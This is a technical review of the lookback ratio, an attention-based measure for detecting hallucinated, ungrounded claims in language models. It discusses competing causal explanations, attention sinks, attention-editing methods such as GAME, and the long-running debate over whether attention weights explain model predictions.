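*LEMON* illustrates the mismatch with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Both models described a restaurant in Santa Barbara and wrongly stated that it was open from Monday to Sunday, although the record listed no opening hours for Monday. At the token "Sunday", the two models' lookback ratios (1,024 for each), paired by layer and head number, had a correlation of 0.04. Head 13 in layer 30 had a ratio close to the maximum in Llama-2 and close to zero in Mistral.

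The result was similar for 104 hallucinated words that the two models shared, with an average correlation of 0.07 and a maximum of 0.19. Heads are much more consistent within a model. Wang, Jin and colleagues calculated each head's average split of attention on two random halves of their grounded data, and the two sets of averages had a correlation of at least 0.9999. The figures are not directly comparable, because averages over many tokens agree better than single tokens do, but each head clearly has a stable pattern of attention that can't be inferred from its head number.

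A head's index can identify a similar head in two models when one is built from the other. LLaVA-7B is an image model built on the text model Vicuna-7B. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* found a cosine similarity of 0.81 between the two models' attention maps for the heads most involved in LLaVA's hallucinations.

### Mapping 1,600 heads to 1,024

Chuang and colleagues wanted to use their 7B detector on Llama-2-13B-Chat, which has 1,600 heads, without labeling new responses. They ran the 13B model on text generated by the 7B model, which gave them ratios from both models for each training example. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts each of the 7B model's 1,024 ratios from all 1,600 ratios of the 13B model.

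If $x$ contains the 13B ratios, the regression estimates the 7B ratios as $Mx + c$. The 7B classifier, with coefficients $w$ and constant $b$, then calculates

$$w^\top(Mx + c) + b = (M^\top w)^\top x + (w^\top c + b).$$

This is a new classifier for the 13B model with coefficients $M^\top w$. The regression finds those coefficients without labels of its own. It doesn't need to match heads one to one, because several 13B heads together can substitute for one 7B head.

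| Training → test data | Spans: 13B detector | Spans: mapped 7B detector | Windows: 13B detector | Windows: mapped 7B detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers → summaries | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Summaries → answers | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Separate answers → answers | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

On predefined spans, the mapped detector scores well above chance but 0.06 to 0.13 lower than a detector trained on the 13B model. On windows, it scores almost as high as the 13B detector, mainly because that detector is weak there.

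Part of the loss on spans could come from overfitting. The regression has 1,601 parameters for each 7B head, including the constant, so it can fit up to about that many training examples exactly, including their noise. The summarization data came from only 1,000 articles, each supplying one or a few spans.

Chuang and colleagues also used the mapped detector to steer the 13B model. When the detector was trained on CNN/DM summaries, steering raised the share of XSum summaries that GPT-4o accepted by 3.2 percentage points, from 52.9%. The 7B model gained 9.6 points with its own detector. The same detector brought the 13B model no significant improvement on Natural Questions, where it had been trained on neither the model nor the task.

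## Why attention leaving the passage predicts ungrounded claims

Lookback ratios predict ungrounded claims better than chance in most tests, but the shift in attention may not cause the claims. It could result from an earlier error, or something else could cause both. Four possible explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Why errors and unusual ratios go together | Prediction |
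|---|---|---|
| Missing input | No head fetches the detail from the passage, so the model takes one from memory or from its own text | Directing attention to the right part of the passage prevents the error |
| Self-conditioning | Later text builds on an early invention | Errors come in runs, and ratios change mostly after the first error |
| Position | Late text contains more errors and also has different ratios | The signal disappears among tokens at the same position |
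| General uncertainty | Attention changes whenever the model is unsure | The signal also appears without a passage |

### Missing input

The first explanation is the intuition behind the Lookback Lens. If no attention head moves the opening hours from a business record to the sentence about them, the model has to get the hours it states from somewhere else.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that do this copying. They hid a short sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only the hidden sentence could answer. A head counted as copying a token if its largest attention weight was on that token in the hidden sentence while the model was writing the same token. The head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence that it copied:

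$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. In models from four families, only about 3% to 6% of the heads scored above 0.1.

When the researchers then switched off the 50 highest-scoring of these heads, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the test. Switching off 50 random heads lowered scores much less. In one example, the hidden sentence said the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. Without its retrieval heads, a version of Llama-2-7B still wrote fluently but recommended going to the beach. With only some of these heads switched off, models tended to leave out part of the answer, for example mentioning the sandwich but not the park.

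The effect also appeared in ordinary question answering. Wu and colleagues used recent news articles so that Mistral-7B-Instruct could not answer from memory. Switching off retrieval heads reduced the F1 of its answers (here a measure of overlap with the correct answer) by up to 23.1%, while switching off random heads made no significant difference.

This is good causal evidence that a model needs certain heads to use a passage, but weaker evidence about lookback ratios. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which is often an attention sink. That token counts as part of the prompt, so a head's lookback ratio stays the same if all its attention to the hidden sentence moves there. The ratio also stays the same if a head copies from the wrong sentence, which Wu and colleagues observed too. Failure to retrieve the right information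 can therefore explain the error without explaining why the ratio would fall.

Other experiments support the idea that ungrounded content comes from the model's memory. Besides its attention heads, each transformer layer has a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately and probably stores much of what the model learned in training. *ParamMute* (2025) tested the effect of adjusting feed-forward networks that are unusually active during unfaithful answers. Turning them up made unfaithful answers more probable and faithful ones somewhat less probable, while turning them down made unfaithful answers less probable and had only a mild effect on faithful ones. This shows that some ungrounded content comes from these networks, but not whether attention to the passage had dropped first.

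Translation research has measured the balance between source and output more directly. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, worked backwards from the model's preferred next token and divided the credit for it among all earlier tokens. The shares add up to 1 at every step:

$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{output}) = 1.$$

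A source share of 0.7 means that an estimated 70% of the influence on a prediction comes from the sentence the model is translating. Unlike an attention weight, this estimate accounts for a token's influence through the whole network.

Voita and colleagues compared ordinary training, in which the model only continues correct translations, with a method that also trains it on its own translations. The second method gave the source a larger share of the influence on the model's output. According to earlier work they cite, it also reduces hallucinations.

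Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, tested whether a low source contribution predicts translations that have nothing to do with the source. They gave each model five example translations in the prompt. For Tower, a translation model built on Llama-2-7B, the AUROC was 0.97 from German to English and 0.89 from English to Russian. For Llama-2-7B itself, it was 0.52 from English to Russian, which is close to chance.

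The difference seems to come from the kind of error. Tower's bad translations were usually exact copies of one of the example translations, while Llama-2's were not. In one case, the source contributed only about a quarter as much as the first example. Because the examples are also part of the prompt, a ratio that counts the whole prompt could have stayed high. If missing input is the right explanation, the passage-only features that Matys and colleagues use should fit that explanation better than the original lookback ratio.

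### Self-conditioning

Everything a model writes becomes part of its input. If it writes, without support from the passage, that happy hour runs from 4 pm to 7 pm, it can then recommend arriving before seven. The recommendation is also ungrounded, but the model based it on its own output.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the effect with questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly. The models then supported their wrong answers with more false claims. When asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models apparently had the information to avoid most of these errors, but they had already committed to an answer.

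Part of the mechanism may be a simple repetition effect. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that models give a higher probability to any token that already appears in their context, even a random one. Tokens with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001 could become 10 to 100 times as probable. The model's own output is also part of its context, so an invented name probably gets a similar boost the next time a name could fit.

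In an experiment that bears more directly on attention leaving the source, Voita and colleagues gave their translation model the beginning of an unrelated sentence and had it continue. The source's share of influence dropped sharply at every position, even when the unrelated beginning was only one token long. Bad output can therefore reduce the influence of the source, so a shift in attention may be a consequence of an earlier error. However, an unrelated sentence is a much bigger disruption than a wrong opening time, and the experiment used a small translation model with a separate network for reading the source.

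In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how errors follow one another in long factual answers. Qwen3 models answered without a passage, and another model checked their claims on the web. For the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely, with a rate of about 50% after an unsupported claim and 29% after a supported one.

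Errors would also cluster if some topics were harder than others. To check this, Chakrabarti looked only at answers with both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. This rules out differences in difficulty between topics, but some parts of an answer can still be harder than others.

Chakrabarti also intervened after the first error. As the rest of the answer was generated, a stronger model from the same family reduced the probability of tokens on which the two models' estimates differed unusually. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. When the intervention covered only the text between two claims, it prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. Breaking the chain from one error to the next seems to help, but some of the improvement could come from the stronger model's information about which tokens to avoid.

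None of these experiments on runs of errors measured lookback ratios. Under self-conditioning, the ratio should be fairly normal at the first invented token, because there is no invention to build on yet, and should change afterwards. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) has a suitable design, comparing the first token of each hallucinated span with later ones, but it does so for signals such as token probability. The same comparison for lookback ratios would have to include grounded spans, because correct text also builds on what came before it.

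### Position as a common cause

If text late in the output contains more errors and also has different lookback ratios, a classifier can predict errors from the ratios even if neither affects the other.

In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured how faithful each part of a summary is to the source document. They broke the summaries into small factual statements, scored each statement by how strongly the source supported it, and divided each summary into five equal parts. The table gives average scores for long summaries of Wikipedia texts about 7,000 tokens long. The last three rows come from a separate experiment.

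| Summaries | 1st fifth | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, repeated | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Llama with more influence from the document | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Llama summarizing in chunks | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Across eight document lengths, the last fifth of Llama's summaries was 3 to 12 points less faithful than the average of the first four fifths. Mistral's summaries showed no consistent decline. In human-written summaries of news articles, faithfulness dipped in the middle and then recovered, so summaries don't have to become less faithful toward the end.

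Yang and colleagues also found that Llama put nearly four times as much attention on the last sentence of its summary as on the first or middle one, while Mistral's attention was about equal across all three. They take this as a sign that attention to the output is associated with hallucination. But the contrast is between only two models, so any other difference between Llama and Mistral could explain the result just as well.

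The last two rows are more informative. A decoding method that increases the document's influence on the next token made the first four fifths more faithful but left the last fifth at 0.64, so too little influence from the document is probably not the only reason for the late errors. Summarizing the document in chunks and merging the results removed most of the decline. This shortens both the input and the output at each step, so the result doesn't show which of the two matters.

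The effect of position is easy to confuse with the effect of length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, for one model, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Longer responses have more opportunities for error, and at a constant error rate per token, a response about six times as long would raise 27% to 85%. Even this simple effect of length can make a detector look good. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that response length alone often detected hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods did.

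A token's position also affects attention in normal text. Voita and colleagues found that the source share falls as a translation gets longer, and Zaranis and colleagues found the same near the end of language models' translations. Position's effect on the lookback ratio is harder to predict, because the ratio also depends on length and can rise while the total attention on the prompt falls. A classifier can use a change in either direction.

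Image models provide the clearest evidence of how misleading this can be. *HaloProbe* (2026) compares how strongly a model attends to the image when it mentions real objects and when it mentions invented ones. Attention is higher on average for real objects, but at the same position in the caption it is often as high or higher for invented ones. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

| Position | Image attention, real objects | Image attention, invented objects |
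|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.30 (80 mentions) | 0.32 (20 mentions) |
| Late | 0.10 (20 mentions) | 0.12 (80 mentions) |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Invented objects get more attention in both rows but less on average, because most of them appear late in the text, when attention to the image is low. A detector that flags low attention would work here, but only because it would be flagging late text.

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) edits captions to test how an object's position affects two attention-based detectors. Removing the sentences before an object moves it earlier in the caption, and both detectors then gave lower hallucination scores. When those sentences were instead replaced with text that contains no information about the image, the object's position stayed roughly the same and the scores were almost unchanged. A rule that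 uses only position behaves much like this.

However, position is probably only part of the explanation. The HaloProbe comparison averages over all heads and layers, which can hide differences between individual heads. Wang, Jin and colleagues controlled for position and found that individual heads in image models still distinguished real from invented objects. Chuang and colleagues did not report such a control for text.

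Late position may itself be a proxy for having little left to describe. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, confirmed that invented objects cluster late in captions. They then cropped each image to about a third of its area, which left fewer objects to describe. In another test, they put two sentences about the image in the prompt and asked for other details. Invented objects appeared earlier in both tests. The researchers conclude that models invent objects when they run out of things they can recognize but keep generating text to complete the description.

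Summaries might work the same way. Once a model has covered the main points of a short article, it has fewer supported details left to add if it must keep writing. If so, comparing tokens at the same position would remove only part of the problem, because a summary may use up the material in one article after 50 tokens and in another after 500.

### General uncertainty

Lookback ratios also predicted wrong answers on TriviaQA, where models answered from memory. Grounding alone can't explain this result, because the prompt contained a question but no passage. The ratio might reflect attention to the question.

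Attention might instead change whenever a model's output is uncertain. More specifically, Binkowski and colleagues suggest that lookback ratios respond mainly to attention concentrating on a few output tokens. This could happen with or without a passage.

On closed-book questions, different models show different patterns. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* reports that attention in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B was more spread out during wrong answers. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, the spread changed little, but most heads had a higher self-weight, which tends to lower the lookback ratio. Most heads in Llama and Mistral had a lower self-weight, though this change was weaker. Wrong answers could therefore lower the ratio in one model and raise it in another. Uncertainty would then explain why attention changes, but not why it leaves the passage.

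A model can also be wrong without being uncertain. Chakrabarti found that a model's next-token uncertainty jumped at the first unsupported claim but fell by half within one token. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another error than for the first error in a run. A detector that measures only uncertainty should therefore become less sensitive as a run of errors continues. If lookback ratios stayed unusual throughout the run, self-conditioning would explain them better than uncertainty would.

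The results from *LEMON* also suggest that attention carries information beyond the model's uncertainty. Its detector outperformed token probabilities without using them, and adding them improved it further. If attention only reflected the same uncertainty, combining the two should have helped very little. But LEMON uses the whole network of attention weights, so lookback ratios could add less information beyond uncertainty.

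### Editing attention

If too little attention to the passage causes ungrounded claims, increasing it should prevent some of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing*, tried this with a system called GAME. It adds a bias $b_i$ to each attention score before the softmax:

$$\alpha = \text{softmax}(s + \eta\, b).$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. With a flat bias of 1 on every prompt token and 0 on the output, the edit multiplies the odds of attending to the prompt by $e^\eta$. For example, a head with a prompt mass of 0.6 has odds of 1.5, and $\eta = 1$ raises them to about 4.1, or a mass of 0.80.

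GAME writes eight tokens at a time, and a classifier trained on lookback ratios scores each piece. If the score is too low, GAME edits the attention and writes the piece again. The direction of the edit depends on the head. GAME calculates how the classifier's score $c$ changes with each head's lookback ratio $v_k$, which for logistic regression is

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial v_k} = c(1-c)\,w_k.$$

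Since $c(1-c)$ is positive, the direction depends only on the sign of the coefficient $w_k$. GAME shifts attention towards the prompt in heads with clearly positive coefficients and away from it in heads with clearly negative ones. It leaves the other heads unchanged.

The researchers tested Llama-2-7B on 1,000 XSum articles and on questions from Natural Questions. The XSum score is the share of summaries that GPT-4o accepted, and the Natural Questions score is the share of answers that matched a reference.

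| Method | XSum | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.490 | 0.712 |
| Same bias for every head | 0.539 | 0.717 |
| GAME, with a direction for each head | 0.590 | 0.732 |
| Lookback Lens choosing among samples | 0.583 | 0.742 |

The full GAME system clearly helps on XSum, but the result does not show how much of the improvement comes from increasing attention to the passage. GAME moves some heads' attention away from the prompt, and it did better than a version that pushed every head's attention towards it. Its classifier also helps choose the text, because GAME scores each new attempt and keeps the best one if none passes. The Lookback Lens gets almost the same improvement on XSum by choosing among samples, without editing any attention weights.

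The version with the same bias for every head comes closer to testing the causal claim. It produced 49 more acceptable summaries per 1,000 articles, but only about 5 more correct answers per 1,000 questions. Even in this version, it is unclear how much of the extra attention went to the passage.

The standard bias in these experiments is $b_i = 1/i$, where $i$ is the token's position. At $\eta = 1$, it multiplies the first token's weight by 2.72 before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The factor is only 1.11 for the tenth token and 1.01 for the hundredth. If the count starts at the beginning of the prompt, as the formula implies, most of the boost goes to a few opening tokens, which are often instructions. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues used the flat bias instead, the XSum score fell from 0.590 to 0.543. If the improvement came from more attention to the article, the flat bias should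 have done at least as well.

Stronger edits also damage the writing. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, was 0.240 without an edit and 0.242 at a strength of 1, but fell to 0.083 at a strength of 5. An edit may disrupt other things the heads do, so a failed edit doesn't prove that attention is irrelevant.

A cleaner experiment would edit only the attention to the sentence that contains the answer and leave out the classifier's selection step. As controls, it would apply an equally strong edit to an irrelevant sentence and to randomly chosen heads. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends a comparison in which the emphasized passage is wrong. If the model then repeats the wrong information, the edit has made it use the passage, but if it becomes more accurate, the improvement must have another cause.

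Researchers also test individual heads by patching, which means running the model on two versions of an input and replacing one head's output in the first run with its output from the second. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) uses this method on image models and finds some heads that increase hallucination and others that reduce it. This supports treating heads differently, as GAME does. But patching, like erasing a head, doesn't show whether the head's attention weights caused the effect.

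### How the explanations fit together

All four explanations could apply to the same response. A model might cover the main points of an article and run short of supported details. There is then nothing useful for its retrieval heads to find for the next sentence, so the model becomes less certain and adds a plausible detail from memory. The next sentence builds on that detail, which shifts more attention to the output. Late position, missing input, uncertainty and self-conditioning would all contribute to what the classifier detects.

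The strongest evidence is that missing input and self-conditioning cause errors. The evidence that either explains why lookback ratios work is much weaker, because most of the relevant experiments did not measure these ratios. General uncertainty, or something like it, most naturally explains the closed-book results, but it doesn't predict a consistent direction. Position is the most serious alternative, because it could produce much of the signal even if the ratios had nothing to do with grounding.

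Reduced attention to the prompt does not by itself explain hallucination. A model can invent an answer while its retrieval heads attend to the first prompt token, and it can copy the wrong part of the prompt. GAME also worked better when it shifted some heads' attention away from the prompt.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations using the existing RAGTruth dataset, which marks where each ungrounded span begins and ends. They could compare ratios just before the span, at its first token and further inside it. Each of these tokens would need to be matched with a grounded token that was at a similar position, followed a prompt of similar length and had a similar probability under the model. A difference at the first token would favor missing input, while one that appeared only later would favor self-conditioning. If the difference disappeared after matching, position or uncertainty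 would be enough to explain the signal.

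## Attention weight and actual influence on the output

The lookback ratio measures only the weights that an attention head gives to the vectors it passes on. When attention moves from the passage to the output, the passage's influence on the output may therefore change by a different amount or not at all.

### Weights and value vectors

Because an attention head adds up value vectors scaled by their attention weights, a large weight on a short vector adds little to the output. For example, a token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of (0.1, 0) contributes (0.09, 0), while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of (0, 4) contributes (0, 0.4). The second token's contribution is more than four times as large, even though its weight is a ninth of the first token's.

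Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.9 to the only prompt token and 0.1 to the only output token, and their contributions to the head's output have lengths of 0.09 and 0.4. The lookback ratio would be 0.9, but the same ratio calculated from the lengths would be 0.09/(0.09 + 0.4), or about 0.18.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a correction of this kind. They combine the two steps that turn a token's incoming vector $x$ into a possible update of the model's vectors:

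$$f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O.$$

The part in brackets is the value vector, and $W^O$ is the head's output matrix. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ puts on token $j$, the head's update at position $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j).$$

Their measure of token $j$'s contribution is the length $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$.

They tested it on BERT, an older transformer that reads a whole text at once, using 992 extracts from Wikipedia. In a typical head, the length of the vector $f(x)$ varied by about 22% around its average, but in the most variable head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The correction mattered most for punctuation and for the separator that marks the end of a paragraph, which got large weights but had short vectors and so contributed little. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, compared with −0.06 for ordinary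 tokens.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether the correction helps identify the word a translation model is using. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest attention weight or the largest contribution, and compared these choices with human alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions.

Those figures use the step after the model produced the English word. With the step that produced the word, the error rates were 47.7% and 41.4%. This supports Matys and colleagues' choice of the later step to describe a token, at least for translation models with separate attention to the source.

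A vector's length is still an incomplete measure of its influence. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel out, and later layers may not use what a head adds.

The correction has not clearly improved detection either. When Ogasa and Arase replaced raw weights with corrected ones in their own detector, F1 went from 0.563 to 0.556 on question answering, from 0.553 to 0.552 on business descriptions, and from 0.427 to 0.445 on summaries. However, their features cover only attention within the output, so they leave out the first prompt token, where the correction probably matters most for a lookback ratio.

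### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights must sum to 1, even if no earlier token is useful for the current step. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that Llama-2-7B puts much of the unneeded attention on the first token in all but the lowest two layers. They named such tokens attention sinks. They argue that every later position can attend to the first tokens, so training can easily turn them into sinks.

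One experiment tested whether the meaning of a text's first tokens matters. Llama-2-13B read a long book but could attend to only 1,024 tokens at a time. With the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 5,158. With the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their content.

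*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measured how common attention sinks are by counting the heads in which the first token received an average weight above 0.3 in 64-token texts. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model behind the original Lookback Lens, about 93% of heads met this criterion. The share tends to be lower in longer texts.

In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists similar findings for BERT, image transformers and the language model OLMo. Gu and colleagues also trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to 1. No sinks appeared, so the surplus weight seems to be at least part of the cause of sinks.

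The first token can't attend to anything after it, so its vectors are the same whatever passage follows. A head that puts all its weight on this token therefore gets no information from the rest of the prompt.

A sink can still affect the model. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the sink's contribution as a shared bias, meaning that the same vector is added at every position, and warns that a short vector can still matter.

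Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in image transformers. Some have value vectors close to zero, which lets a head add almost nothing to the output. Others have value vectors of normal length and send the same information to many positions. Replacing the value of a near-zero sink with exactly zero changed little, but removing the attention to it disrupted the model, presumably because the weight went to other tokens. A sink in these image models can collect information from the whole image because tokens attend in both directions, whereas the first token of a language model can't attend to the passage that comes after it.

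### How the first token changes the ratio

Because Chuang and colleagues average over the whole prompt, attention to a sink at its start counts as looking back.

Suppose there are 900 prompt tokens and 100 generated tokens. A head puts 0.70 of its attention weight on the first token, 0.05 on the rest of the prompt and 0.25 on the output. The mean weights are 0.75/900 = 0.00083 for the prompt and 0.25/100 = 0.0025 for the output, so the lookback ratio is 0.25. Excluding the first token lowers the prompt's mean to 0.05/899 = 0.000056 and the ratio to about 0.02.

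The table compares this head with three other ways of dividing the attention.

| First token | Rest of prompt | Output | Lookback ratio | Ratio without first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The first three rows have the same lookback ratio, although the mass on the rest of the prompt ranges from 0 to 0.25. That mass is 0.05 in both the first and last rows, but the ratio in the last row is half as large because the only change is a shift in the head's attention from the sink to the output.

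A head that stops reading the passage could move from the first row to the second, like the retrieval heads Wu and colleagues studied.

Kobayashi and colleagues' correction would reduce the problem without removing the token. If the first token's vector were a tenth as long as the others, its mass of 0.70 would count as 0.07, and the ratio in the first row would be about 0.05.

The effect can also differ between layers. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports on models that mix ordinary layers with sliding-window layers, which can attend only to nearby text. In these models, only the ordinary layers have a sink at the first token. The same lookback ratio could therefore mean quite different things in the two kinds of layer, although a classifier with a separate coefficient for each head can partly account for this.

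Leaving out the first token would bring the ratio closer to what it is supposed to measure, but might make the detector worse. A head that puts most of its weight on a sink, such as the first token, may do so because no other token is relevant, and that could be evidence of an ungrounded claim. Using the first token's weight as a separate input would let training determine how much it matters.

### SinkProbe's argument

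Binkowski and colleagues argue that lookback ratios already work partly by registering sinks. In symbols, the average weight that their detector SinkProbe calculates for each token, its sink score, is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{u=i}^{T}A_{u,i}.$$

Here $A_{u,i}$ is the attention weight from position $u$ to token $i$, and $T$ is the length of the whole text. No formula converts sink scores into lookback ratios, but the two are related because a sink leaves less weight for all other tokens.

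An attention sink's effect on the lookback ratio depends on where the sink is. If heads put a lot of weight on a comma in the output, the original ratio falls and Binkowski and colleagues' reversed version rises. If they put it on the first prompt token, the original ratio rises, but this doesn't show that the model is using the passage. Binkowski and colleagues expect sinks in the output to be closely associated with hallucination, and sinks in the prompt to be a less consistent sign of anything.

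Their measurements partly support this. In Llama-3.2-3B, the strongest sink was almost always in the prompt, but weaker sinks were increasingly likely to be in the output, especially in answers to math problems. SinkProbe performed much better with two to five sinks per head than with one. The sinks were mostly special tokens, spaces, punctuation and answer markers. This also complicates the self-conditioning explanation, because a low lookback ratio may only mean that heads are attending to a comma in the output, not that the model is building on an earlier claim.

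Binkowski and colleagues suggest that the useful sinks are those with long value vectors, which can change a head's output substantially. In two tests with Llama-3.2-3B, the middle layers that mattered most to the classifier were also those where the length of the attention output differed most between wrong and correct answers, but other layers did not fit this pattern. The attention output is a sum over many tokens, so its length doesn't show what the sinks contributed. The strongest sink is usually the first token, which has a short value vector, yet it was a good signal on its own.

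The researchers call their evidence correlational. SinkProbe's small lead over lookback ratios in most of their tests isn't conclusive, since two features can predict the same errors for different reasons. A more direct test would be to recalculate the lookback ratios without the strongest sinks in the prompt, then without those in the output, and compare how much accuracy drops in each case.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

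Researchers were arguing about what attention weights mean well before the Lookback Lens. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied attention layers on top of recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

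Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. The average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word, was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. In one negative movie review, the network put most of its attention on "waste", but a different set of weights that favored "was" gave almost the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

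Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second test, in which Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text without showing that any trained network would produce them. Some of the tasks also hardly needed attention. On one set of news articles, a network with equal weights for all words had an F1 of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned weights.

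Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to make predictions similar to the original model's but with different attention weights. They then gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word without seeing its neighbors. If the alternative weights were as meaningful as the originals, they should have helped this model just as much.

| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anemia | Short movie reviews | Long movie reviews |
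|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the network with different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The values are F1 scores, and the two medical tasks use hospital records. The original weights were clearly better on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one. Whether that is enough depends on whether the reader wants a plausible account of a prediction or a faithful description of how the model reached it.

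*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both positions rest mainly on experiments, so they may not hold for other kinds of models. According to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), most of this work dealt with models that classify text rather than write it.

### What a detector needs from attention

A lookback-ratio detector uses the attention weights that the model produced, so it doesn't matter that other weights could have led to the same text. The detector can work even if these weights don't cause the error, as long as they differ often enough between grounded and ungrounded text. Test scores measure directly whether they do.

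In this dispute, Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment with the simpler model comes closest to how a lookback-ratio detector uses attention weights. It shows that a second model can get useful information from the weights even if they are not a faithful explanation. However, their second model predicted the same labels as the first, whereas a detector has to predict when the first model is wrong.

The objections about value vectors and sinks are more relevant. If a ratio changes because attention moves between a sink and the output, it may still predict errors on familiar data. But a new prompt format could change which tokens act as sinks, so coefficients learned from the old format might no longer fit. Testing on new formats would reveal this problem even if the detector scored well on the original data.

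All the objections matter when someone uses the detector to explain an error. Chuang and colleagues chose attention partly because they consider it an understandable measure of how much weight the context gets. That measure can be misleading, because a head can have a lookback ratio of 0.25 with no attention on the passage, as in the worked case. Predicting errors is also not enough for attention editing, which works only if changing the weights changes the text as intended.

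### Indirect routes from the passage

Jain and Wallace suspected that their networks' attention was hard to interpret because each word's vector already contained information from other words. They found much higher correlations, from 0.48 to 0.84, in simpler networks that process each word separately before attention combines them. Transformers mix information across tokens in every layer, so they have the same problem.

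For example, an article might say that a museum opened in 1987. A summary states the year in its first sentence and later mentions "the 1987 opening". The model can take the second mention from its own first sentence, so the lookback ratio may fall even though the date originally came from the article.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, developed a method for tracing such routes. They start with any measure of how much each token directly influences a later one, set negative values to zero and rescale the rest so that the influences on each generated token sum to 1. If the matrix $A$ contains these direct influences, the total influences are

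$$Y = A(I-A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct influence, the second covers routes through one intermediate token, and so on.

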